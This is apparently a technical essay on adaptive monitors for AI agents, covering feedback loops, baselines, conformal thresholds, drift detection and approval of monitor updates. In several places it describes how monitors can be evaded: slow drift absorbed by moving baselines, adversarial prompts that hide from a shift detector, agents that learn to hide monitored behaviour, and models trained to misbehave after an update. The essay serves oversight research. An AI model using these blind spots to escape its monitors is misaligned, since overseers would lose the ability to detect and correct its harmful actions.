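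The theorem behind the budget assumes that the disturbance from adaptation fades as the system approaches its target. A monitor with noisy labels violates this assumption because its updates keep disturbing it. Eslami and Yu also note that different agents may control different terms of the condition, so no agent can check it alone. This point applies better to monitors, since control of a monitor's budget is similarly divided among the agent's developers, the monitor's operator and the reviewers, who determine the delay.

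Neither paper tested a language-model agent. Eslami and Yu simulated systems with two physical variables, and they acknowledge that their constants may be hard to estimate for decisions that involve large language models.

### When both sides learn

In these examples the plant reacts but doesn't learn. A small game, based on the earlier example of an agent that leaks data by email or file upload, shows what can change when it does learn. Let x be how far the agent leans toward email and y how far the monitor leans toward watching email, with negative values meaning a lean toward uploads. The monitor updates to increase the product xy, which is positive when it is watching the route the agent favors, and the agent updates to decrease it. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing its own value.

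If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

x(n + 1) = x(n) − 0.1 · y(n)

y(n + 1) = y(n) + 0.1 · x(n)

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that the squared distance from the balance point grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01 at every step. After 500 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01²⁵⁰, or about 12. The pair spirals outward, circling the balance point about eight times, even though each side follows the correct slope for its own goal.

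Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by 28 percent over 5,000 updates. Slowing only one side, known as time-scale separation, doesn't stop it either, since the squared distance still grows overall whenever both step sizes are positive. The method fails here because the fast side never settles. If the monitor stays fixed at y = 1, for example, the agent's lean toward uploads grows forever.

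Leakage can make both sides settle. With a step size of 0.1 and a leakage coefficient of 0.2, each side first shrinks its value by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, at every step. The squared distance is then multiplied by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704 per step, so after 500 steps the distance has fallen to about 1/1,800 of its starting value. If both sides use the same step size η and leakage coefficient σ, the spiral shrinks when η < 2σ/(1 + σ²).

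An operator can't usually add leakage to an attacker, but leakage in the monitor alone is enough in this game if its coefficient is larger than the agent's step. An agent that rewrites its strategy after every refusal takes large steps, and leakage strong enough to match them would keep the monitor from learning much. Leakage also looks better in this game than it should, because its pull happens to point at the balance point. Having the monitor move only after it sees the agent's latest move helps a little, since the pair keeps circling but no longer spirals outward.

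### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general condition for retraining to settle when a model affects its own future data. It uses the following quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far their distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
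- γ is the least curvature of the loss. (It is unrelated to the adaptation gain.)

If the operator retrains fully in each round on data from the previous model, the distance to the resting point is multiplied by at most ρ = εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if

ε < γ/β

Ten rounds remove at least 99.9 percent of the initial distance when ρ = 0.5, but the guaranteed reduction is only 65 percent when ρ = 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped.

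Retraining can settle on a model that further retraining would leave unchanged, but that model isn't necessarily the best one. In one example, the forecast for a biased coin affects how it lands. If changing the forecast's parameter by 1 shifts the outcome's probability by 0.2, the best parameter is a third larger than the one retraining settles on.

Whether slower learning helps depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose that when the operator raises a monitor's threshold by 1, the agent's reaction moves the best threshold by r. Full retraining then multiplies the error by r. Moving the threshold only a fifth of the way to its retrained value multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2 · (1 − r).

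| Reaction r | Full retraining multiplies the error by | Moving a fifth of the way multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A negative r can arise if leniency attracts more harmful requests, so a higher threshold makes a lower one necessary. Full retraining then overshoots by more each time, and smaller steps fix this. A positive r can arise if a lower threshold leads attackers to disguise their requests, so the threshold has to fall again. If r is above 1, no step size helps, and the operator has to weaken the reaction, for example by telling the agent less about why an action was blocked. This agrees with *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), which finds that γ/β is also the sharp threshold for gradient descent.

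If r is between −1 and 1 and a is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks however late the reaction comes, as long as the operator scores old cases again with the current monitor. Each new error is then a weighted sum of earlier errors, with weights 1 − a and a · r, and the absolute values of these weights add up to less than 1.

### What later work changed

Monitors often break the sensitivity condition because they block at a threshold. A tiny change in the threshold can flip a verdict and change everything the agent does next. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which makes actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff. It also repeats an example from the 2020 paper in which the best setting is 0 whenever the current one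 is above ½, and 1 otherwise, so retraining on the latest data makes the setting alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

One remedy is to choose at random among all the models an online learner has produced, rather than look for a single stable one. If the learner has low regret, this mixture is provably nearly stable however the data react, meaning that no fixed model would do much better on the data the mixture generates. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it when ρ is above 1 is PPAD-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

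In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round also brings the setting itself close to ½, because each new round counts for less and the steps shrink. A monitor that keeps all its data is damped in the same way, but it also reacts more and more slowly to a new agent.

Random choice is directly useful against an agent that learns. The monitor in the earlier example, which switched between email and uploads every week, caught almost nothing. A monitor that picks one of the two at random each week covers the right one about half the time, as long as the agent can't tell which version is running. The theorem doesn't guarantee this benefit because its kind of stability ignores how the agent would have reacted to other models, a flaw that Arora and colleagues found in ordinary regret.

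Other papers have relaxed different assumptions:

- *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the requirement that the loss be convex in the model's parameters, in exchange for a different limit on how the data react.
- *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) measures the learner against a target that also moves over time, which suits an agent that its developers keep updating.
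- *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reach stability with few deployments, even when the data react strongly. That matters for a monitor because people are exposed to every version while the loop settles.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) still assumes the original condition, ρ < 1, for one of its methods. The method lets the loop settle for a while, then averages the later models to reduce noise. The waiting time grows like 1/(1 − ρ), so it is about ten times as long at ρ = 0.95 as at ρ = 0.5.

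### Which side should be slower

Larger updates help a monitor keep up with a changing agent but make it more sensitive to noise. Suppose the monitor corrects a fraction a of its measured error after each batch, the best threshold drifts by 0.01 per batch, and random labeling mistakes throw off the measured error by about 1. If labels arrive without delay, the monitor's threshold lags the best one by 0.01/a, and noise moves it by about √(a/(2 − a)).

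| Fraction a corrected per batch | Lag behind the agent | Movement caused by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The best compromise is near a = 0.07. If labels arrive 30 batches late and the operator uses the original verdicts, that value makes the updates unstable. Avoiding overshoot then requires a = 0.012, which raises the lag to 0.83. Faster reviews would help this monitor more than any change to its learning rate.

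Which side should change more slowly depends on how the agent changes. If it changes through new releases, these should be far enough apart for the monitor to settle between them, which can take months. Suppose reviewers label cases four weeks late and the operator updates the monitor weekly with a = 0.082, the fastest setting without overshoot. After a new release, the monitor gets no labels for the new agent's behaviour for four weeks and needs about 20 weeks in total to remove 90 percent of the error. With monthly releases, it would always be correcting for an agent that had already been replaced. Labelling the new agent's behaviour during testing, before the release, removes most of this lag.

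An agent that changes through its memory may adapt within hours, too fast for the monitor to keep up by retraining. The monitor then has to update more slowly than the agent, and its assessments have to be based on the agent's settled behaviour. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) takes this approach in training a controller together with a safety certificate, a learned function that checks whether the controlled system is heading toward its target. The controller learns fastest and the certificate more slowly. Similarly, *SafeCoEvo* updates its rules after every task and its guard less often. But a slow monitor works only if the agent's behaviour settles, which may not happen if the agent is trying to evade the monitor. Training a model against its monitor can also weaken the monitor's signal, because the model may learn to hide the monitored behaviour instead of stopping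 it.

Slow learning also can't be the only protection against irreversible actions. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out that late labels can support retraining but can't repair an irreversible action, and that a fast mechanism can rely only on what it can observe immediately. If an agent can delete backups or send money, the operator therefore needs fixed limits that apply at once, such as a cap on each payment, so that the monitor can safely learn slowly.

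## Choosing a fixed or a moving baseline

Many monitors use a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, and raise an alarm when new behaviour departs from it. The operator can keep this record fixed, for example to the agent's first month in use, or let it move so that it always covers the latest month. Suppose a coding agent changed about 10 files per task in January and, after a steady rise, changes about 30 in June. A monitor with a baseline fixed in January would raise an alarm, but one with a moving baseline would not, because June is close to May. Neither comparison shows whether the agent has learned to handle larger tasks or has started editing files it should leave alone.

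### Five agents and two control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process changes. A control chart uses the mean and standard deviation of past readings, and raises an alarm when a new reading falls too many standard deviations from the mean. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies such charts to a group of simulated AI agents.

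The group had five agents, each running GPT-4o-mini with its own database of memories, and 50 questions to answer. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the other ten, such as "What is the weather today?", had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with the answers to a fifth of the questions and received updates only for its own share, so it had to ask the others for the rest. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than chance. Agents that stored new answers and favoured recent ones did much better, so a healthy group had to keep changing its stored answers.

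Helm and colleagues measured how much the group's answers differed between any two steps and condensed them into one reading per step. The fixed chart set its limits from the readings at steps 100 to 300 and kept them. The moving chart recalculated its limits at every step from the latest 200 readings. Although no agent was misbehaving, the readings drifted below the fixed chart's lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. The moving chart's limits followed the drift, so the readings mostly stayed inside them.

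The experiment was easier than live monitoring in one respect, because the method calculated each reading from the whole run, including later steps. A live monitor would have to fix its scale in advance using a reference period. Helm and colleagues warn that an adversary active during that period can influence every later measurement.

### What a moving baseline forgets

A moving baseline can detect a lasting change only for a limited time. Helm and colleagues prove this for independent readings that follow one distribution until a sudden shift adds a constant to all later readings. Once the window contains only readings from after the shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate, because the new reading and the average contain the same shift, which cancels when the chart subtracts one from the other.

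In practice, most of the power can disappear much sooner. Suppose the readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they jump by 4σ and stay there, and the alarm limits are three standard deviations from the mean.

| Steps since the jump | Chance of an alarm, 200-step moving baseline | Chance of an alarm, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 43% | 84% |
| 20 | 14% | 84% |
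| 50 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 84% |
| 200 or more | 0.3% | 84% |

The moving chart will almost certainly raise an alarm in the first few steps after the jump, but if the operator dismisses it, the chart will soon stop repeating it. After 50 steps, an alarm is less likely than it was before the jump, because the window then mixes old and new readings, which increases its standard deviation and widens the limits.

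### Slow drift

A steady trend may not even cause that first burst of alarms. The average of the latest 200 readings reflects behaviour from about 100 steps ago. If behaviour drifts by 0.02σ per step, the newest reading is on average only 2σ from the baseline however long the drift lasts, even though behaviour moves 20σ in 1,000 steps. The average gap exceeds 3σ only if the drift is faster than 0.03σ per step.

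Random variation will still push some readings over the limit. The number depends on the source of the chart's standard deviation. The table assumes that the trend has lasted at least 200 steps.

| Drift per step | Movement in 1,000 steps | Alarms per 1,000 steps, σ from an older stable record | Alarms per 1,000 steps, σ from the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01σ | 10σ | 23 | 7 |
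| 0.02σ | 20σ | 160 | 5 |
| 0.03σ | 30σ | 500 | 1 |
| 0.05σ | 50σ | 980 | Almost 0 |

The last column follows the rule that Helm and colleagues used. A trend spreads out the readings in the window, which raises their standard deviation and widens the chart's limits. The average gap never exceeds about 1.74 of the window's standard deviations, however steep a steady trend becomes. An operator who uses a moving average should therefore take the standard deviation from an older, stable record. The chart will then miss fewer drifts, but it can still miss slow ones. A drift of 0.005σ per step moves the behaviour 5σ over 1,000 steps but adds only about four alarms in that time.

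### The learning-security trade-off

Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning and security. A fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while a moving baseline can absorb harmful change that happens slowly enough. In their simulation of an agent that turned against the group, the chart with the moving baseline raised clear alarms when the agent changed suddenly. When the agent changed gradually, the readings mostly stayed within the limits, and the other agents' accuracy slowly fell, ending lower than after the sudden change.

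Helm and colleagues prove that both kinds of baseline can fail. With a moving baseline, harmful change can accumulate up to some ceiling while the alarm rate stays arbitrarily close to its ordinary level. With a fixed baseline, a legitimate shift larger than the alarm limit is almost certain to cause a false alarm if the reference record is long enough. The moving-baseline proof assumes that the readings would be independent and follow one distribution if nobody interfered, and that harmful acts affect them in a regular way. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption fails in their own simulation. The result still explains the mechanism well, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how much harm a real monitor would miss.

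The theorem also states that each kind of baseline succeeds where the other fails, but the proof covers only the failures, and neither success is guaranteed. A moving baseline will raise false alarms if a new release changes the agent overnight for good reasons, and a fixed baseline can miss harmful change that stays within its limits.

The wider claim, that no monitoring procedure can allow all legitimate learning and also catch every adversary, is a conjecture. It is plausible for a monitor that measures only how much behaviour has changed, since learning and sabotage can change behaviour by the same amount. It is less convincing when the monitor has other evidence, such as labelled cases, tool-call records or a developer's account of what the agent was supposed to learn. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even with richer access, but they call this an open question.

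### Thresholds that follow the error rate

If labels are available, a monitor can adjust its threshold to keep its error rate near a target. One method comes from conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to produce sets of answers that contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. The usual guarantee requires past and new cases to be interchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed that requirement with a simple update:

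αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level the method uses at step t, and γ is the step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. After an error, αₜ falls and the next set gets wider.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that moves a score threshold q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α)

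To control false alarms, a monitor could apply this rule to harmless actions, with eₜ = 1 whenever it flags one for scoring above q. With a target of 1 percent and a step size η of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495, and each harmless action that passes lowers it by 0.0005.

If all scores lie between 0 and B and the threshold starts in that range, then after T cases

|average error − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT)

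With B = 1, the bound is 21/T, so the false-alarm rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 harmless actions and within 0.21 points after 10,000. The proof relies on the fact that the threshold stays bounded. When the threshold is above the highest score, the monitor flags nothing, so the threshold falls. When it is below the lowest score, the monitor flags everything, so the threshold rises. Since every surplus error moves the threshold, the surplus of errors must also be bounded.

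This argument assumes nothing about where the cases come from, so it holds even if the agent reacts to the threshold. By contrast, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that an ordinary conformal bound loses its guarantee once a controller built on it is in use, because the controller changes the data.

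Gibbs and Candès tested their update on forecasts of stock-market volatility, aiming for intervals that contained the true value 90 percent of the time. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four for which a fixed level clearly failed. For these four, the adaptive method's success rate over any two years stayed close to 90 percent, with deviations about as small as chance alone would produce. The fixed level's success rate strayed far from 90 percent, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

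### Labels and misleading averages

A volatility forecaster learns the true value the next day, but a monitor's operator learns of most misses only through audits. Suppose the operator wants the monitor to miss at most 10 percent of harmful actions and adjusts the threshold after each known catch or miss. If reviewers see every flagged action but random audits find only a tenth of the misses, the updates will hold the recorded miss rate at 10 percent while the true rate settles at about 53 percent. Counting each audited miss ten times, as in the earlier audit example, corrects this. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) shows that this kind of threshold tracking is a form of proportional control, so late labels can make the threshold swing here too.

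Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If harmful actions are spread evenly across days, a monitor that misses all of them on one day in twenty and none on the other days has a miss rate of 5 percent. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a deliberately useless predictor that ignores the data and outputs either every possible answer or none on a fixed schedule, yet meets its target exactly at the end of each cycle. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) also warns that long-run calibration does not protect against poor coverage in a particular period. An operator should therefore check the error rate by week and by kind of harm.

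Holding the average error rate very close to its target can also make individual decisions worse. A perfectly set threshold with a 10 percent error rate makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, typically give or take about 30 by chance. A rule that forces the count closer to 1,000 has to move the threshold away from its best value to offset this chance variation.

Gui and colleagues show how guaranteeing a rule's error rate on any data can worsen its performance on stable data. Suppose a rule must keep its average error over T cases within a constant times T^(−β) of its target, whatever the data. If the data are in fact stable, the number of cases on which the rule and a perfect threshold disagree grows at least like √T when β is at most ½, which is no faster than the disagreements caused by having to learn the threshold. When β is larger, the number grows at least like T^β. A constant step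 size corresponds to β = 1, so the threshold never stops fluctuating. Steps that shrink over time let it settle, but *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that steps that are too small adapt slowly when the data change.

### A calibrated threshold that stays fixed

The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, which raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ, uses labels only once, before release. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below ε, the operator takes n safe examples and picks the largest λ for which

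(n/(n + 1)) · (share of examples flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 safe examples and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most four of the examples. With fewer than 19, no threshold can meet that limit. This rule controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps the rate under the limit for all but a small, chosen fraction of sets, but it flags less and usually needs more examples.

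Schirmer and colleagues compared these rules with sequential tests, which collect evidence as the output grows and need a separate statistical model for each step. On solutions to mathematics problems, the sequential tests tended to catch more wrong answers, but much later. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. An operator can also calibrate the threshold to limit missed detections rather than false alarms, which then become more frequent, whereas the sequential tests can guarantee only the false-alarm rate.

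The fixed threshold needs no labels after deployment, and nobody can shift it by influencing reviews, but its guarantee no longer holds once the traffic changes. The adaptive threshold keeps its long-run guarantee through any change but needs a steady supply of correct labels. For a monitor with few labels, the fixed threshold is the better starting point, provided something else warns the operator when the traffic has changed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly combines a locked threshold for agent monitors with an audit of how well the frozen monitor transfers.

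### Detecting a change without labels

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a detector that gives this kind of warning. It compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 80 percent of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 50 percent of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit calibrated on harmless traffic.

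Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In each test, 500 harmless prompts preceded 300 changed ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8 percent of the tests, the detector raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the alarm came after about 40 prompts on average. The detector always raised an alarm eventually, so all the failures were false alarms. But a switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is easy to detect, and the tests measured changes in the scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate.

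A monitor's performance depends heavily on the makeup and size of its reference record. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when harmless traffic came from several sources, including code and creative writing. Setting the alarm threshold using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. When changed prompts gradually rose to 30 percent of the traffic, a detector with a reference of 100 scores detected the change in 4 of 10 streams, while one with a reference of 500 detected it in all 10.

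When attackers had optimised prompts to make one classifier score them as safe, the detector watching that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. A baseline built from a monitor's own scores therefore can't reveal harm that the monitor fails to recognise.

Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resembled the new traffic, which is a different method from Gibbs and Candès's update. For three of the four classifiers, nearly all the weights fell to the same minimum value, so the repair had almost no effect. Compressing each classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers helped, though Leong measured the recovery on only one kind of change. The share of cases whose prediction set contained the true label rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama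 Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90 percent.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, since a frozen one will eventually flag benign drift. But a rolling reference used alone brings back the forgetting that Helm and colleagues describe. Leong also recommends that alarms trigger human review rather than automatic blocking, which makes a frozen reference's false alarms much less disruptive.

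### Using both baselines

An operator can keep a moving baseline for daily alarms and an anchored one for total change. Let S be the newest reading, m the average of the latest 200 readings, and m₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation of a record that people have checked. The monitor then calculates two numbers:

Daily change = (S − m)/σ₀

Total change = (m − m₀)/σ₀

Suppose the daily alarm fires at 3 and the total alarm at 5, in either direction. The daily alarm catches sudden changes and doesn't keep firing over changes that people have already accepted. The total alarm catches slow ones:

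| Drift per step | Steps until the total alarm | Movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02σ₀ | 350 | 7σ₀ |
| 0.005σ₀ | 1,100 | 5.5σ₀ |
| 0.001σ₀ | 5,100 | 5.1σ₀ |

A slower drift rate delays the alarm on total drift but doesn't let the behaviour move further before somebody reviews it. Legitimate learning also triggers a review whenever it moves the agent to the limit. At 0.005σ₀ per step, reviews would come roughly every 1,000 steps, which is manageable if a step lasts an hour but not if it lasts a second. The operator can raise the limit for harmless measures, such as answer length, and keep it low for measures such as password use and deletions.

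A frozen copy of the monitor should score both the anchored record and the new behaviour so that the readings stay comparable. Giving the agent the same tasks each time, as Helm and colleagues did with their 50 questions, also prevents changes in users' requests from looking like changes in the agent.

Neither number can show whether a large total change is legitimate. Helm and colleagues note that honest agents adapting to a changed environment can move the readings just as an adversary can. A person has to decide, and it should be someone responsible for safety who does not answer to the agent's developers. The developers can explain what the agent was supposed to learn, but they have an interest in keeping it running. The decision shouldn't be left to the monitor either, because it may have learned from the period in question. The reviewer needs transcripts of similar tasks from the anchored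 period and from now, including actions the agent used to refuse or ask about.

If the reviewer accepts the change, the current behaviour can become the new anchor. If not, the operator may have to roll back the agent or the monitor. The first anchor should stay on file either way, because a reviewer who sees only the latest step may approve ten changes of 5σ₀ in the same direction, which add up to 50σ₀.

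## Accepting, freezing or reversing an update

A retrained monitor doesn't decide anything until the operator puts it into service. The operator can also hold it back while collecting more evidence, or return to an earlier version if the current one is faulty. Limits in the update rule restrict how far a version can move, but a monitor can lose an important ability without moving far. Somebody therefore still has to test each version before it blocks or passes real actions.

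### A test that rejects unstable controllers

*Stable adaptive control with online learning* (Kim and Ng, 2004) gives a test of this kind for control systems, backed by a proof. Any learning algorithm can propose new gains for a controller, and the test checks each proposal before the controller uses it. Flight tests alone would be too slow, because showing convincingly that 100 aircraft can each fly safely for 10,000 hours would take a million flight hours.

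Checking each controller separately is not enough. Suppose that two numbers, p and q, describe a plant's state, and that two controllers change them as follows at each step:

First controller: p becomes 0.9p, and q becomes 10p + 0.9q

Second controller: p becomes 0.9p + 10q, and q becomes 0.9q

If either controller is used permanently, a disturbance grows to about 39 times its original size and then dies out. If the two alternate at each step, a state of (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 10) and then (100.81, 9), and it keeps growing about a hundredfold every two steps.

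The test therefore looks at sequences of controllers. The plant follows x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where x is the state, u the control signal and w a disturbance. With gains K, the control signal is u = Kx, so each step multiplies the state by D = A + BK. The test requires that

σ_max(D(t) · D(t − 1) · … · D(t − N + 1)) ≤ 1 − ε

where σ_max is the most that the product of the last N steps can magnify any state. For each proposal, the test calculates what would happen if the new gains stayed in use for one step, two steps and so on up to N. If any of these products breaks the condition, the controller keeps its current gains. Every disturbance then loses at least a fraction ε of its size every N steps, so the state stays bounded whatever the learning algorithm proposes.

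With N = 150 and ε = 0.1, the test allowed the two controllers to alternate only about every 140 steps, and the system remained stable. Kim and Ng also simulated a Boeing 747 whose learning algorithm had a subtle bug that very occasionally made its estimate of a sensor's noise negative. The design software then returned gains that made the aircraft ignore its sensors and oscillate more and more widely. The test rejected those gains, although it wasn't designed with this bug in mind.

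The theorem assumes that the designers know A and B, that they start with a stable controller, and that the gains and disturbances are bounded. It guarantees little about performance, because for N = 150 the proof's bound on the state is more than 10⁴⁸ times the largest disturbance.

### Why a monitor has no equally general test

The test works because anyone who knows A and B can calculate the effect of new gains without trying them. Nobody has such equations for an agent with tools, memory and users. Kim and Ng suggest checking every plant in a set when the dynamics are uncertain, but nobody can list all the ways an agent might react. Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov assume only that at least one candidate controller would stabilise the plant. However, their method chooses between controllers by measured performance, and most of a monitor's misses go unmeasured. A stability test would also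 accept a monitor that flags nothing.

Testing a model's outputs cannot establish that its next update will be safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every possible input and still behave differently after the same training step. For example, suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights. One has weights of 1 and 1, and the other has 10 and 0.1, so both return the input unchanged. Each is then trained for one step of size 0.1 on a single example, in which an input of 1 should give 1.1, with half the squared error as the loss. Given an input of 1, the first model now returns 1.02, but the second returns 2.00, because its large weight magnifies the change in its small one.

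Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed safety tests but misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. They trained the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. It does mean that an operator has to test every new version, since a version that passes can misbehave after the next update.

### What an agent update does to a frozen monitor

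A monitor can need retesting even if it hasn't changed. This is clearest for activation monitors, which read a model's internal states, usually through a simple linear classifier called a probe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes to screen for misuse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and retested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. With six layers of each model and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 combinations.

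Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others fine-tuned it with small sets of added weights (LoRA). Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A "big drop" is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 counts as unusable.

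| Update to the model | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, probes for personal data had a big drop in 57 percent of combinations, compared with 8 percent for refusal probes. AUC also understates the practical loss. The harmful-request probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUC, but with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, they caught 10 percentage points fewer of the harmful ones.

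Duan then tried to predict the losses from facts available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and the geometry of the probe. For updates left out of the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was about 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best simple table of averages. For a model left out of the training data, the predictor was hardly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). Such predictions can help an operator decide which probes to test first, which Duan describes as triage, but Duan warns that they must not replace testing.

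Most of the damage was repairable, because fine-tuning had moved the signal inside the model without erasing it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new internal states to the old ones, and gave the mapped states to the frozen probe. In a separate set of 216 combinations, this repaired all 111 that needed it. A combination counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-data probes returned to about their original 0.855. The repair requires a copy of the old model, so an operator who saves only old monitors can't use it.

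Both models were small, and neither was trying to evade its probes. The problem probably extends beyond this set-up, though. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) also report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that safety classifiers collapse when their input embeddings drift.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose an operator accepts any update that loses no more than 1 percent of the previous version's detection rate. After 20 such updates, the monitor may retain only 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, of its original rate. A monitor that began by catching 95 percent of harmful actions could then be catching only 78 percent, even though every update met the limit.

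Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates manufacturers that keep proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compares rules for deciding which versions to approve. In one simulation, each proposal was slightly worse overall than the version in use. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients that the program detects.

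| Approval rule | Proposals get worse | Proposals improve, then vary |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each proposed update only with the monitor's first version protects against a slow decline below that version's performance, but the monitor could still lose everything it has gained since. An operator should therefore also compare the update with the best version so far and the version in use.

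These simulations mostly assumed that the patient population did not change. When the ranking of the versions changed over time, comparing each update with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, against 0.773 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that the usual protection against bio-creep holds only while the data distribution stays the same. A monitor's operator can at least rerun the old versions on current transcripts.

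### How small a loss a test can reveal

A test on 200 harmful cases is too small to enforce a 1 percent limit. If the true detection rate is 95 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. Results between 92 and 98 percent are therefore unremarkable. If the operator accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the test has an 80 percent chance of revealing a loss only when the loss is 4 to 5 points. Revealing a fall from 95 to 94 percent equally reliably would take about 3,100 harmful cases.

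Running both versions on the same cases helps, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Even then, the new version has to miss five cases that the old one caught, and catch none that the old one missed, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the two versions were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the old one 1 time in 32.

The small test is better at detecting accumulated losses than the loss from a single update. In the example of 20 updates, the detection rate falls to about 90 percent after five. If the operator knows the first version's rate well, a test on 200 cases at that point has roughly an 80 percent chance of revealing the decline, although it would probably have missed the loss from each update.

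Another problem with reusing the same test cases is that developers gradually learn what passes. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling developers only whether an update passed. Even these answers can shape the next proposal, so a sequence of 20 updates could involve any of 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, different tests. Dividing the permitted error rate by a million would block nearly every update. The paper's procedures approve far more of the good updates by using the similarity between successive versions and reusing the permitted error rate after each approval.

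### Letting measured risk choose the response

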